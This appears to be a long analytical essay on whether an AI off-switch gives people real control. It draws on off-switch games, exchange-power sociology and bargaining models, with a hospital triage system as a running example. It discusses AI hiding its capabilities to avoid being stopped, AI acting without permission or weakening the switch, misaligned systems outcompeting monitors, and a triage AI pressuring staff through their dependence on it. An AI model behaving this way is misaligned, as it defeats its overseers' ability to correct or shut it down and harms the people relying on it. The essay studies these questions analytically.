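Suppose Alice has let Rob make all her bookings for years, so that the confusion and missed trains from switching Rob off would leave her 20 worse off. She would then reject the hotel only if it were worth less than −20 to her, and the gain from asking her would drop from 8 to 2. If the loss from switching Rob off were 40, the gain from asking would be zero, because the worst hotel Rob might book would be no worse for her than doing without Rob.

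There is a limit to how bad the hotel can be. If *U* instead follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), a worse outcome is always possible, so the gain shrinks but never disappears.

| *C* | Chance that the human switches off | Average *U* in those cases | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 16% | −1.53 | 0.083 |
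| 2 | 2.3% | −2.37 | 0.008 |

In this example, half of all proposals are harmful. When switching off has no cost (*C* = 0), the human stops all of the harmful ones. At *C* = 1 the human lets about two-thirds of them through, and at *C* = 2 about 95 per cent. The gain from human control of the switch at *C* = 2 is about a fiftieth of the gain at *C* = 0. The human still stops the most harmful proposals, provided the human recognises them.

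The main theorem still holds after the change. Deferring to a rational human who knows *U* is never worse than acting at once, whatever *C* is, so the robot has no new reason to disable the switch. But the switch is less effective at correcting the robot, because a human who depends on the robot has good reason not to press it.

Much depends on what the human must give up to reject a proposal. The game treats rejecting a proposal and switching off the robot as the same move, which makes no difference when both are worth 0. In a hospital, their values can differ greatly. If the director can reject one day's ranking and keep the rest of the system running, the hospital loses little, and the top row of the table applies. An outage cost of 60 or 90 matters when the only way to reject the ranking is to turn off the whole system.

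### What the human knows

The human in the original game knows *U*, but a medical director may not know why the system ranked one patient above another. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't.

In one of their examples, a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI writes code that suits either the old or the new version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have the following values if the code runs:

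| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new version | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks first, a user with the old version should refuse, because running the code is worth either 3 or −5, which average −1. A user with the new version should agree. Always asking is worth 1 on average. The two do better, averaging 7/4, if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, because the user can then infer which code the AI has written from whether it asks. So an AI will sometimes do best by acting without permission, even if it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

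The user's ignorance is more dangerous when an outage is harmful. Suppose, going beyond the paper, that refusing means a loss of 2. If the AI always asks, a user with the old version expects −1 from agreeing and −2 from refusing, and so agrees. Half the time, the computer then crashes, for a loss of 5. The user would rather have refused and lost 2, but couldn't tell this case from the one where agreeing gains 3. If the AI asks only about new-version code, the same user knows that agreeing would cause a crash, and so refuses.

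Giving the user more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, Garber and colleagues let the user see the full version number instead of just the first digit. The best joint policy then has the AI ask less often, because acting alone on one type of code and asking about the other is now worth 4/3 instead of 1. However, if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. These results describe the best play in a single round between parties with the same goals. Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs may not include everything people care about, so the highest-scoring policy is not always the one people should want.

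Neth argues that an AI with the right uncertainty might not always defer, even to a human who knows what they want. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that designers might want an AI to give extra weight to worst cases, and such an AI may avoid information that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sophisticated AI would have to allow for its own mistakes.

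Neth's other objection is that the human may answer wrongly. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5. If the chance that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she prefers is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking. Adding an outage cost of 5 to Neth's example reduces the gain from asking to 0.125 and the tolerable error rate to about 0.3 per cent.

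Neth accepts that Rob can be rational to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because it seemed to make it unnecessary to give an AI the right goals, and giving it the right initial beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard.

Even if the switch itself works perfectly, other people often have to carry out the shutdown order. An engineer at the provider who is told to cut off a hospital's triage system at two in the morning will want to be sure that the order is intended. The more damage the outage would do, the more likely the engineer is to call back and check before acting.

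### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A shutdown switch can prevent harm without being used if someone else changes course to avoid a shutdown. Suppose the provider could correct the triage ranking at a cost of 1 a day. Losing the hospital's business would cost it 2 a day, so it would make the correction if it expected the hospital to leave otherwise. But the ranking does 25 a day of harm, and leaving would cost the hospital 60. A provider that knows these figures can leave the ranking uncorrected, since the hospital would mostly hurt itself by leaving. The hospital might still bluff, and it has a strong reason to keep its outage cost secret.

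Emerson and his fellow sociologist Karen Cook tested his theory in the laboratory by having people bargain for profit in networks that determined who could deal with whom and how much each deal was worth. People with better alternatives tended to get better terms. In *The value of exchange*, the sociologist Linda Molm studied how much the quality of the alternatives mattered, which for the hospital means the quality of its fallback. People had more power over a partner when their exchanges with other partners were worth more. The value of those exchanges mattered about as much as whether other partners were available at all, both when people negotiated terms and when they gave something and hoped for something in return.

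Much of the earlier work covered only negotiated, binding deals. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use power less when they exchanged favours without agreeing terms, and its experiment partly supported the specific predictions. Reindl and Kittel's review of about forty years of research on exchange networks lists trust, commitment and fairness among the other influences on behaviour. A hospital that has worked with the same provider for ten years may therefore press it less hard than the daily figures suggest.

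These experiments mainly concern power that comes from having alternatives. A threat of shutdown by someone who has no alternative is closer to punishment, and Molm spent ten years studying how people use punishment in exchange relations. In the first phase, which Molm describes in *The early research*, Molm compared equivalent structures of power to reward and power to punish. In the second, Molm built and tested a theory of coercion. In the main networks studied, everyone could reward and punish their partners, and anyone who punished a partner risked retaliation.

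People in every position in the network very rarely punished their partners, even when they had a strong incentive to coerce them. In *The structural determination of power use*, Molm calls this one of the most consistent and surprising findings. Molm (1997) also reports in *Dependence and risk* that punishment declined before it had any chance of changing the partner's behaviour.

Punishment takes more effort than withholding rewards. Someone with good alternatives puts pressure on a dependent partner just by dealing with somebody else, perhaps without meaning to. Punishment works only if the punisher watches what the partner does and responds to each failure. That could partly explain why people punish badly. Molm identified three reasons they seldom punish at all: fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness. The people with the most reason to demand better treatment would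 also have been hurt most by losing what they already received.

Molm (1997) explains in *The effects of coercion* that when people had only one kind of power, the power to punish affected exchange as much as the power to reward. Punishment was therefore not inherently weak. When Molm removed the risk of retaliation, people used punishment more and it worked better. Similarly, the off-switch is effective if someone uses it, but the people who control it have good reasons not to.

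A hospital may be even more reluctant than Molm's participants. They risked retaliation that might not come, whereas a hospital that shuts off its triage system is certain to lose the service. But hospitals have lawyers and legal duties to patients, which the participants did not. The pattern of giving up early seems the most likely to carry over. If the hospital shuts the system off in the morning and turns it back on that afternoon because the corridors are full, the provider learns that it can simply wait for a shutdown to end.

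Greater mutual dependence may also discourage threats. *Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article drawing on bargaining research, proposes that people use fewer hostile tactics when the total power in a relationship is greater, and more when power is unequal. On this theory, the hospital and the provider should threaten each other less once the provider comes to depend on the hospital's records, but the hospital might still be unable to get its ranking changed.

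Committing to a threat in advance can make it credible. In laboratory gift exchanges, where one person can reward another's generosity, Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that punishment increased cooperation only when it was strong and people had publicly committed to it beforehand. The hospital could announce that it will suspend the system for a week whenever an audit finds that elderly patients wait more than a set time. But at an outage cost of 60 a day, each suspension would cost the hospital 420, and everyone knows that the board could cancel it. A smaller threat is easier to believe. Suspending the system in one ward out of twenty for a day might cost the hospital only 3, but the provider would lose about 0.1 and may not notice.

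### A switch kept for catastrophe

Someone who wants the switch only for disasters can accept nearly all of this. They would say that the most important kind of control is the ability to prevent the worst outcomes, and that a hospital has other ways to negotiate over the ranking of its patients. Suppose a disaster would do 100,000 units of harm and an outage would do 60. The switch-holder should then stop the system if the chance of disaster is more than 0.06 per cent. If dependence raises the harm of an outage to 90, the threshold rises by half but is still tiny, at 0.09 per cent.

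Adding a rare disaster to the earlier calculation has the same effect. Let *U* follow the standard normal distribution except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is −1,000. At *C* = 2, the gain from deferring to the human is then about 1.01, compared with 0.008 without the disaster. With the disaster included, the gain at *C* = 0 is 1.40, so the switch keeps most of its value when *C* rises to 2. Nearly all of the remaining value comes from preventing the disaster.

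*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the general problem of getting AI systems to shut down on request from the narrower problem of getting them to do so when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An AI may reasonably finish some tasks before stopping, so resistance in ordinary cases is weak evidence that it would resist in catastrophic ones. Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that continuing could be very bad, which gives an AI that cares about human preferences a reason to comply.

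Dependence could make a shutdown order a clearer sign that something is wrong. People who lose nothing by switching a system off may do it for a minor reason, but people who would suffer badly from an outage will do it only if they expect leaving the system on to be worse. In the table of normally distributed outcomes, the average harm that the human stops rises from 0.80 to 2.37 as the outage cost goes from 0 to 2. A provider that receives a shutdown order from a hospital with no fallback should suspect either a serious emergency or a mistake.

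I think this is the best argument for relying on an off-switch, and it largely holds for sudden, recognisable disasters. It is weaker when people cannot tell what is happening. The user whose computer crashed had a working switch and would have benefited from using it, but saw only an average that looked tolerable.

The threat of shutdown is also weaker when a disaster consists of many small harms. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the same triage system, and it does 50 units of harm a day in each. If an outage would do 60 units of harm a day at each hospital, every director has good reason to leave the system on, and the total harm is 5,000 units a day. If the harm and the outage cost then both rise by 1 unit a month at each hospital, the harm never exceeds the outage cost, so no director ever shuts the system down.

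Finally, keeping a switch for catastrophes makes sense only if an outage would do much less harm than the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the usual argument for shutdown assumes that stopping the system will not create a greater hazard. That assumption holds for one hospital. If hospitals, power companies and banks all came to rely on the same system, switching it off might do 40,000 units of harm, and whoever held the switch would have to be more than 40 per cent sure of a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm to justify using it.

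## How far AI systems depend on people

So far, most of the losses from a shutdown have fallen on people, but AI systems would also lose something if people stopped dealing with them. The best argument that an off-switch gives control starts from this dependence. People make the chips that AI systems run on, wire and repair the buildings that house them, deliver their electricity, and produce the data they learn from. AI systems also need permission from owners and governments to operate. Since power comes from the other side's dependence, people ought to have a great deal of power over AI systems. On this view, the off-switch is simply the quickest way to withhold something that AI systems cannot get anywhere else.

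The argument is largely right about the present. It supports lasting control only if AI systems continue to need people and people who are needed get good terms.

### What people still supply

Making an advanced chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Losing a single input can halt production.

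Some inputs have very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

| Layer of the AI industry | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
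| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Gallium production (by country) | about 9,800 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 |

These inputs are a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price would matter little. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing them altogether.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could enforce agreements on AI, concludes that governments could halt the production of new chips because so few plants make them. Nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. Existing chips would keep running, however, so halting production would shut AI down only very slowly.

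Data centres and chip factories also need tradespeople. Fore (2026) reports in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* that firms building data centres are struggling to find enough tradespeople, with openings for electricians and pipefitters across the United States. Chip factories are short of technicians who can repair the equipment, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*.

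AI systems depend partly on knowledge that people have never written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on it. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like the right settings for a particular machine.

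People also supply money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that part of the investment in automation may have to come from workers' savings, even while automation reduces their wages. This dependence ends at "breakaway", when income from capital and AI labour is enough to pay for further automation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that output in every major sector of the economy would still fall to zero if people stopped working. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but it would sit idle without people to run it. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

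AI systems depend heavily on people, but it is hard for people to use that dependence as leverage. Tens of millions of people cannot easily stop work together, and doing so would stop much of the economy that feeds them. Losing some inputs would also affect AI systems much later than losing others. They would stop as soon as backup power ran out, but they might run for years without new chips. A hospital that loses its triage system is in difficulty within an hour, so people would probably suffer first in a stand-off over chips or repairs.

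### Doing without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. According to Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips just to avoid powering down. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the result as an industrial base that "grows itself" and could double many times without being limited by human labour.

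Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots mainly lack good enough software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks they break down too often and their hands are too crude. Lee expects companies to keep buying simpler machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, and to hire a person for the rest. That person has to be on site, whether in a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

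Even good robots would take time to build. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. The world's current output of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 3 million a year, it would take ten years to make 30 million robots. These estimates leave out robots that help build other robots, which would eventually speed up production considerably.

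AI systems may come to depend on only a small fraction of humanity long before they can do without people entirely. Cotra points out that if a few thousand workers were enough to keep an AI running, those workers, coerced or willing, could do so against everyone else's wishes. Lee thinks the number needed will stay far higher because the remaining jobs are so varied and widely scattered. A detailed map of the AI supply chain would settle the question, and Cotra would like to see one, but nobody has made it.

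### What being needed is worth

Economists, heads of AI companies and legal scholars have hoped that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in which humanity and AI systems divide one unit of resources. Mohseni assumes that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, which may differ from ours, but makes no claim about what goes on inside them.

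| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources that people get; the AI gets the rest |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI, higher with it) |
| *x̄* | The share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| *x_h* | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| *κ* | Capability: how much the AI achieves of its own goal per unit of resources |
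| *θ* | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people |
| *γ* | The cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of the most it could achieve |
| *δ* | The cost of conflict to people, as a fraction of what they had before AI |
| *α* | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to people's welfare rather than its own goal |

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), so each extra unit of resources helps them less than the last. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 5, people can reach the same welfare with a fifth of the resources, so *x_h* is 0.2.

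The AI achieves *κ*(1 − *x*) of its goal if people get at least *x̄*, and *θ* times that if they get less. At *θ* = 0 it can do nothing without people, which is roughly Cotra's description of the present, and at *θ* = 1 it does not need them.

Much of the argument depends on the difference between the pre-AI baseline, which is what people had before AI existed, and the disagreement point, which is what they would have if they failed to reach an agreement now. Suppose the hospital's clerks and old software were worth 70 units a day before it bought the triage system, but it would have only 40 if it broke with its provider today. The hospital would then accept a contract that left it with 45, even though it would have been better off never buying the system. This can happen without threats or deception, because bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which for people can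 fall well below their baseline.

Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about people at all, so that *α* = 0. With people's help it achieves *κ*(1 − *x*). If bargaining fails, it achieves *κ*(*θ* − *γ*). It gains from an agreement only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ* + *γ*, while people need at least *x_h* to be as well off as before. An agreement that beats both the AI's disagreement point and people's baseline is therefore possible if

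max(*x̄*, *x_h*) < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

The right-hand side is people's leverage, the sum of the AI's need for them (1 − *θ*) and the harm they can do to it (*γ*). If *x_h* is 0.2, *x̄* is no larger and *γ* is zero, exchange can be enough only when *θ* is below 0.8. At *θ* = 0.9, *γ* must be above 0.1, and at *θ* = 1 it must be above 0.2.

Whether an AI gains by cooperating with people does not depend on its capability, *κ*. If *θ* is 0.5 and people get a share of 0.2, an AI with *κ* = 10 achieves 8 with people and 5 without them. An AI with *κ* = 100 achieves 80 and 50. Both achieve 60% more by cooperating, so a very capable AI that still needs people has as much reason to give them that share as a less capable one.

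Meeting the condition means only that a good agreement exists, and people may not get it. In Mohseni's model, the AI's bargaining power, *p*, represents advantages such as patience and speed. As *p* approaches 1, people get only their disagreement payoff or the upkeep that makes them useful, whichever is worth more. If *s* is 5, *x̄* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.5, people then end up with half of what they had before AI, even if the AI could do nothing without them. Providing that half takes less than 8 per cent of the resources. In one illustrative path, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together while *s* stays at 3. Good agreements remain possible until *θ* reaches about 0.67, but people fall below their baseline at about 0.34.

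### When being needed runs out

If *θ* is 1 and *γ* is 0, every unit that people keep is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. They are then as well off as before only if the AI values their welfare enough to make up for what it gives up. Mohseni proves that the required alignment is at least

*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + *b_H*),

where *b_H* is people's pre-AI welfare of 0.63. With *x_h* at 0.2, this is 2 / 2.63, or about 0.76, for *κ* = 10. For *κ* = 100 it is 20 / 20.63, or about 0.97. The numbers mean little by themselves, since they depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. But as *κ* rises, the bound approaches 1 whatever units one chooses, if the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to ours.

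Alignment also has to survive competition between AI systems. Suppose systems that keep more resources spread faster. An aligned system that leaves people 20 per cent of its resources will spread more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing, unless the misaligned system can expect to lose at least 20 per cent in penalties. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 25 per cent, which is enough. But if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than a fifth of the total.

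Mohseni counts retiring a system as a penalty, so an off-switch for individual systems is useful here. If developers shut down every misaligned system they caught, catching slightly more than one in five would be enough. Switching off one system also harms its users much less than switching off all systems would, as long as the others can take over its work.

### Where the off-switch belongs

Mohseni does not assign the off-switch to any one symbol in the bargain, so the rest of this paragraph is an interpretation. Stopping an AI deprives it of whatever it would have achieved, so the off-switch is part of *γ*. A switch that stopped every AI system for good would leave the AI side with nothing, making *γ* equal to *θ*. The right-hand side of the leverage condition would then be 1, and an agreement that kept people above their baseline would be possible at any level of independence, which is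 the model's most encouraging result for people who want to rely on the switch.

Mohseni assumes that *γ* will shrink as AI becomes more capable, because a given amount of harm becomes a smaller fraction of what the AI can achieve. If people can destroy 3 units of output, *γ* is 0.3 when *κ* is 10 but only 0.03 when *κ* is 100. This doesn't apply to a complete off-switch, which removes all of the output, however large it is. It still applies to a switch that reaches only one data centre in twenty, which at *θ* = 0.9 would give a *γ* of about 0.045, less than half of what people need.

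The threat of shutdown must also be believable. Suppose an AI with *θ* = 0.9 faces a switch that would stop it completely, and weighs that loss by its probability. The threat gives people enough leverage only if the chance that someone would carry it out is above about 11 per cent, or above 20 per cent at *θ* = 1. These thresholds are fairly low, but if shutdown would cause a ruinous outage, the chance that the switch-holder would go through with it may be even lower.

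People's lost skills count toward *δ*. Mohseni has in mind losses from fighting, or from an AI that outbids people for land and energy, but forgetting how to manage without the AI has the same effect on the disagreement point. When the hospital's fallback is worth 40 a day, it would lose 30 of the original 70, so *δ* is about 0.43. When the fallback falls to 10, *δ* rises to about 0.86.

*γ* determines the most the AI would concede, and *δ* determines the least people would accept. If *θ* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.5 and *s* = 5, the AI would concede up to 60 per cent of the resources to avoid a breakdown. People would settle for about 9 per cent at the hospital's first value of *δ* and about 2 per cent at the second, although they need 20 per cent to be as well off as before. After losing skills, people would accept much worse agreements, even though the switch is as powerful as ever.

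Sienicki and Sienicki treat preventing a catastrophe separately from recovering after one, but note that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, an engineer who can run a power grid by hand makes an outage less harmful and makes it more believable that someone would order one.

Leverage that rests only on *γ* is not mutualism in Mohseni's sense, because the AI would do better without people. The AI would always have a reason to weaken the switch.

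### Promises from a growing power

People might try to secure good terms before AI becomes independent, but they would face a problem known from the theory of war. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it has the power to change them, so its neighbour may prefer to go to war while it still can.

Mohseni models bargaining between people and AI in two periods. After the first, people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI, and both sides keep what they have. If people don't halt it, the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger. People halt if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the old one, even when some other division would have made both sides better off. A binding promise would prevent this loss, but it would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces it. People would do best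 to arrange the promise early, because they would have to bargain over its terms too, and the AI would be in a stronger position later.

Halting the transition is much less disruptive than an outage because the existing systems stay on. The hospital could similarly refuse the provider's next version and keep its current one. A threat to do this is easier to believe than a threat to go back to paper lists.

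In one computed example, which covered a grid of parameter values, people halted wastefully in 65 per cent of cases when the AI had no alignment and in 86 per cent when alignment (*α*) was 0.8. A moderately aligned AI had already given them all the resources in the first period, so they had more to lose by going on. Wasteful halting disappeared once *α* rose above about 0.995. These percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a somewhat better aligned AI could make people more inclined to stop its development.

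People must also know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by hiding its ability. Suppose it places a value of 10 on continuing to run, and an evaluation would detect the hiding 60 per cent of the time. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 4, so the AI gains overall if the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than that. Under the model's other assumptions, both aligned and misaligned systems hide their ability, so people can infer little about capability from a low score, and discovering that a system hid its ability doesn't help them judge whether it is aligned.

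### Cheap people and modest goals

The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect assumes that an AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for extra resources keeps growing relative to ours as it becomes more capable. This assumption may be false. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values, and 42 per cent of them required alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999. When the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability, no combination required alignment in that range, although 63 per cent still required some alignment.

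Growth could also reduce the share needed to keep people. If *κ* rises from 10 to 100 but *s* rises from 5 to 50, then *x_h* falls to 0.02 and the lower bound on alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni replies that growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to leave people even 2 per cent, and that technology can reduce our need for land, food and energy only so far. The reply is correct when *γ* is zero. With a working off-switch, though, needing a smaller share helps people a great deal, because a fully independent AI would concede their 2 per cent to avoid losing just over 2 per cent of its output. Even a switch with limited reach could cause a loss of that size.

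However, people may want more than consumption. If they also value being able to correct the AI, they need it to be somewhat aligned with them even when its goals are modest. The required alignment doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but it rises with the probability that people will use their control to correct the AI, so the AI needs more goodwill to accept better oversight. The medical director, for example, wants a corrected ranking and would not be satisfied with an AI that left the hospital well funded.

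### An AI that leaves people alone

An AI that no longer needs people might stop dealing with them. Mohseni accepts that people would keep their baseline if the AI took nothing from them, since *δ* would be zero.

In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) gives a reason why an AI might come to depend less on people. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and there is far more energy and material beyond Earth than on it. An AI could cooperate with people while it still needed Earth's factories, and gradually build an industrial base somewhere like Mars. Fighting early would cut it off from the parts it needed most. As the base grew, people would become less able to shut the AI down, and it would have less reason to fight them.

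This argument is about incentives, and Potapov estimates that the project would take several decades to a century with much better robots. It mostly leaves out the years in between, when the AI would still be using land and electricity on Earth. A peaceful departure could also hurt people who had come to depend on the AI. If the triage system left for Mars and took nothing from the hospital, the hospital would still fall from 100 patients a day to 10. For *δ* to be zero, the AI must take nothing and people must still be able to do what they did before it came.

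### Whether independence must rise with capability

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that more capable AI will be more independent. There are reasons to expect at least a long delay between capability and independence. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI will automate thinking before physical work, because there is more data on thinking and software can be copied faster than robots can be built. They expect a period in which AI directs human labourers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, and estimate very roughly that this could raise physical output tenfold. During that period, AI could be far better than people at science and engineering while *θ* stayed close to zero.

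AI's independence from people also depends on whether companies use its abilities. Power stations could keep employing human crews after robots had learned the work. Cotra doubts such a delay would last more than a couple of years within the AI industry, since companies that automated first would produce faster and more cheaply. That seems right for chip factories, but less so for the grid, where regulators have more say. Mohseni also allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI might always depend on them.

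Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to stay useful. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 50 units of chip design or 10 units of bookkeeping, and an hour of human work produces 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both, but for each unit of bookkeeping it does, it gives up 5 units of chip design. It therefore gains if a person does that bookkeeping in exchange for anything less than 5 units. The economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid jobs to survive for this reason, as long as computing is limited.

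Smith notes an exception. If the energy that keeps a bookkeeper alive could instead run one more hour of computing, and that hour produced 10 units of bookkeeping to the bookkeeper's 1, starving the bookkeeper would increase output. Mohseni adds that being useful is not enough. Comparative advantage means that *θ* is less than 1, but people who add 3 per cent to the AI's output cannot live on that if they need 20 per cent of the resources. Most of the horses on American farms and in American cities disappeared while horses were still of some use.

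### Chokepoints

People may get less than their work is worth, even when it is worth a lot. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each will offer to accept less than the others until a group gets only what it would have without an agreement. Mohseni proves that this happens however badly the AI needs the input. Competition among AI systems for human partners raises what people get, but to no more than 1 − *θ*, the whole value of what they add. Leverage requires a chokepoint, an input that the AI can get only from one supplier or from suppliers who act together.

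By this standard, the maker of the lithography machines has a lot of leverage, and an electrician has little, even during a shortage. Electricians could form an industry-wide union, but a data centre can move to another country. Workers with earpieces would have even less leverage. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers may become more interchangeable if an AI tells them what to do with their hands. So AI systems might still need millions of people, hardly any of whom could bargain.

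Chokepoints are not permanent either. Akimitsu finds that mineral supply is concentrated mostly because of where countries have built refineries, not where the ores are. Governments that want secure supplies are trying to build more refining capacity, which would reduce each supplier's leverage over AI.

A computed example shows how unevenly leverage could be distributed. The 5 per cent of the population who control the input that the AI needs stay above their baseline without any alignment until *θ* exceeds 0.92. To stay above theirs, the other 95 per cent need an alignment of 0.81 when *θ* is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority had the small group's values for both, it would need no alignment at *θ* = 0.5. But the assumption fits the hospital, which buys its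 triage from a provider, controls no input that the AI needs and has let its clerks go.

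## Whether the AI or the people who run it hold the power

On Emerson's theory, one party's dependence is the other party's power, so someone should have power over the hospital because it would lose 60 units a day without its triage system. But a city would suffer far more from a month without electricity, and nobody thinks the power grid controls the city. The grid has no wishes about how people live and never threatens to stop unless they change. If AI systems are like the grid, people could depend on them completely without anyone controlling them.

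Emerson's own account supports this objection, because power in his sense shows only when someone makes an unwelcome demand. The figure of 60 is the most the hospital would put up with before leaving, whether or not anyone is demanding anything of it. People's dependence on an AI becomes power over them only if someone or something wants an outcome and can use the dependence to get it.

But an agent may not need to make demands to have power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he speaks. He is plainly powerful, although he demands nothing and meets no resistance. For Abizadeh, power depends on whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, so causing an outcome isn't enough. A man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is then robbed has helped to cause the robbery,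 but this doesn't show that he has power, because he didn't want the robbery to happen. The grid has no power in this sense either, because it doesn't favour any of the many outcomes it causes.

Even if the AI is exactly like the grid, it might still be out of the hospital's control, because people can fail to get what they want without anyone having power over them. The medical director can't get the corrected ranking by switching the AI off, even if nobody opposes the correction.

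The grid also has owners. A company that owned the only power line into a city, and could charge any price and cut off anyone, would have enormous power over the city even though the grid itself has no goals. In many countries, regulators limit what network companies may charge and require them to serve anyone who pays. I suspect these rules are a large part of why depending on the grid feels harmless.

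### If the AI acts as if it has goals

One reply is that an AI, unlike the grid, behaves as if it wants things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player can expect a program to protect its queen without deciding whether the program has feelings.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes a similar view of society as a whole. It proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It says that the printing press and electricity mainly amplified the power of existing actors, whereas AI systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and make trades with little human involvement. The claim is about what AI systems do in society and requires no view about whether they are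 conscious, since we already treat companies as actors without supposing that they have feelings.

Unlike the electricity grid, the triage system decides who waits. Deciding doesn't require wanting anything, though, since a lottery for hospital beds would also decide who waits. Acting as if one has a goal isn't enough for power over people either. A thermostat acts as if it wants the room at 20 degrees, and it will turn up the heating against someone who keeps opening the window, but it can't use the household's need for heat to get the window shut. Keith Dowding, a political scientist quoted at length in Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005), defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. A heating system that left the bedroom cold until someone closed the window would at least be acting as if it had that ability.

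Suppose the nurses start moving elderly patients up the AI's triage list by hand. If the system simply produced the next list, it would be like a power grid, which people depend on but which doesn't counteract what they do. If it moved those patients back down, it would be like a thermostat, which corrects any departure from its setting. If it delayed operating theatre bookings until the nurses gave up, it would be using the hospital's dependence against the hospital, and the staff would be right to treat it as an opponent.

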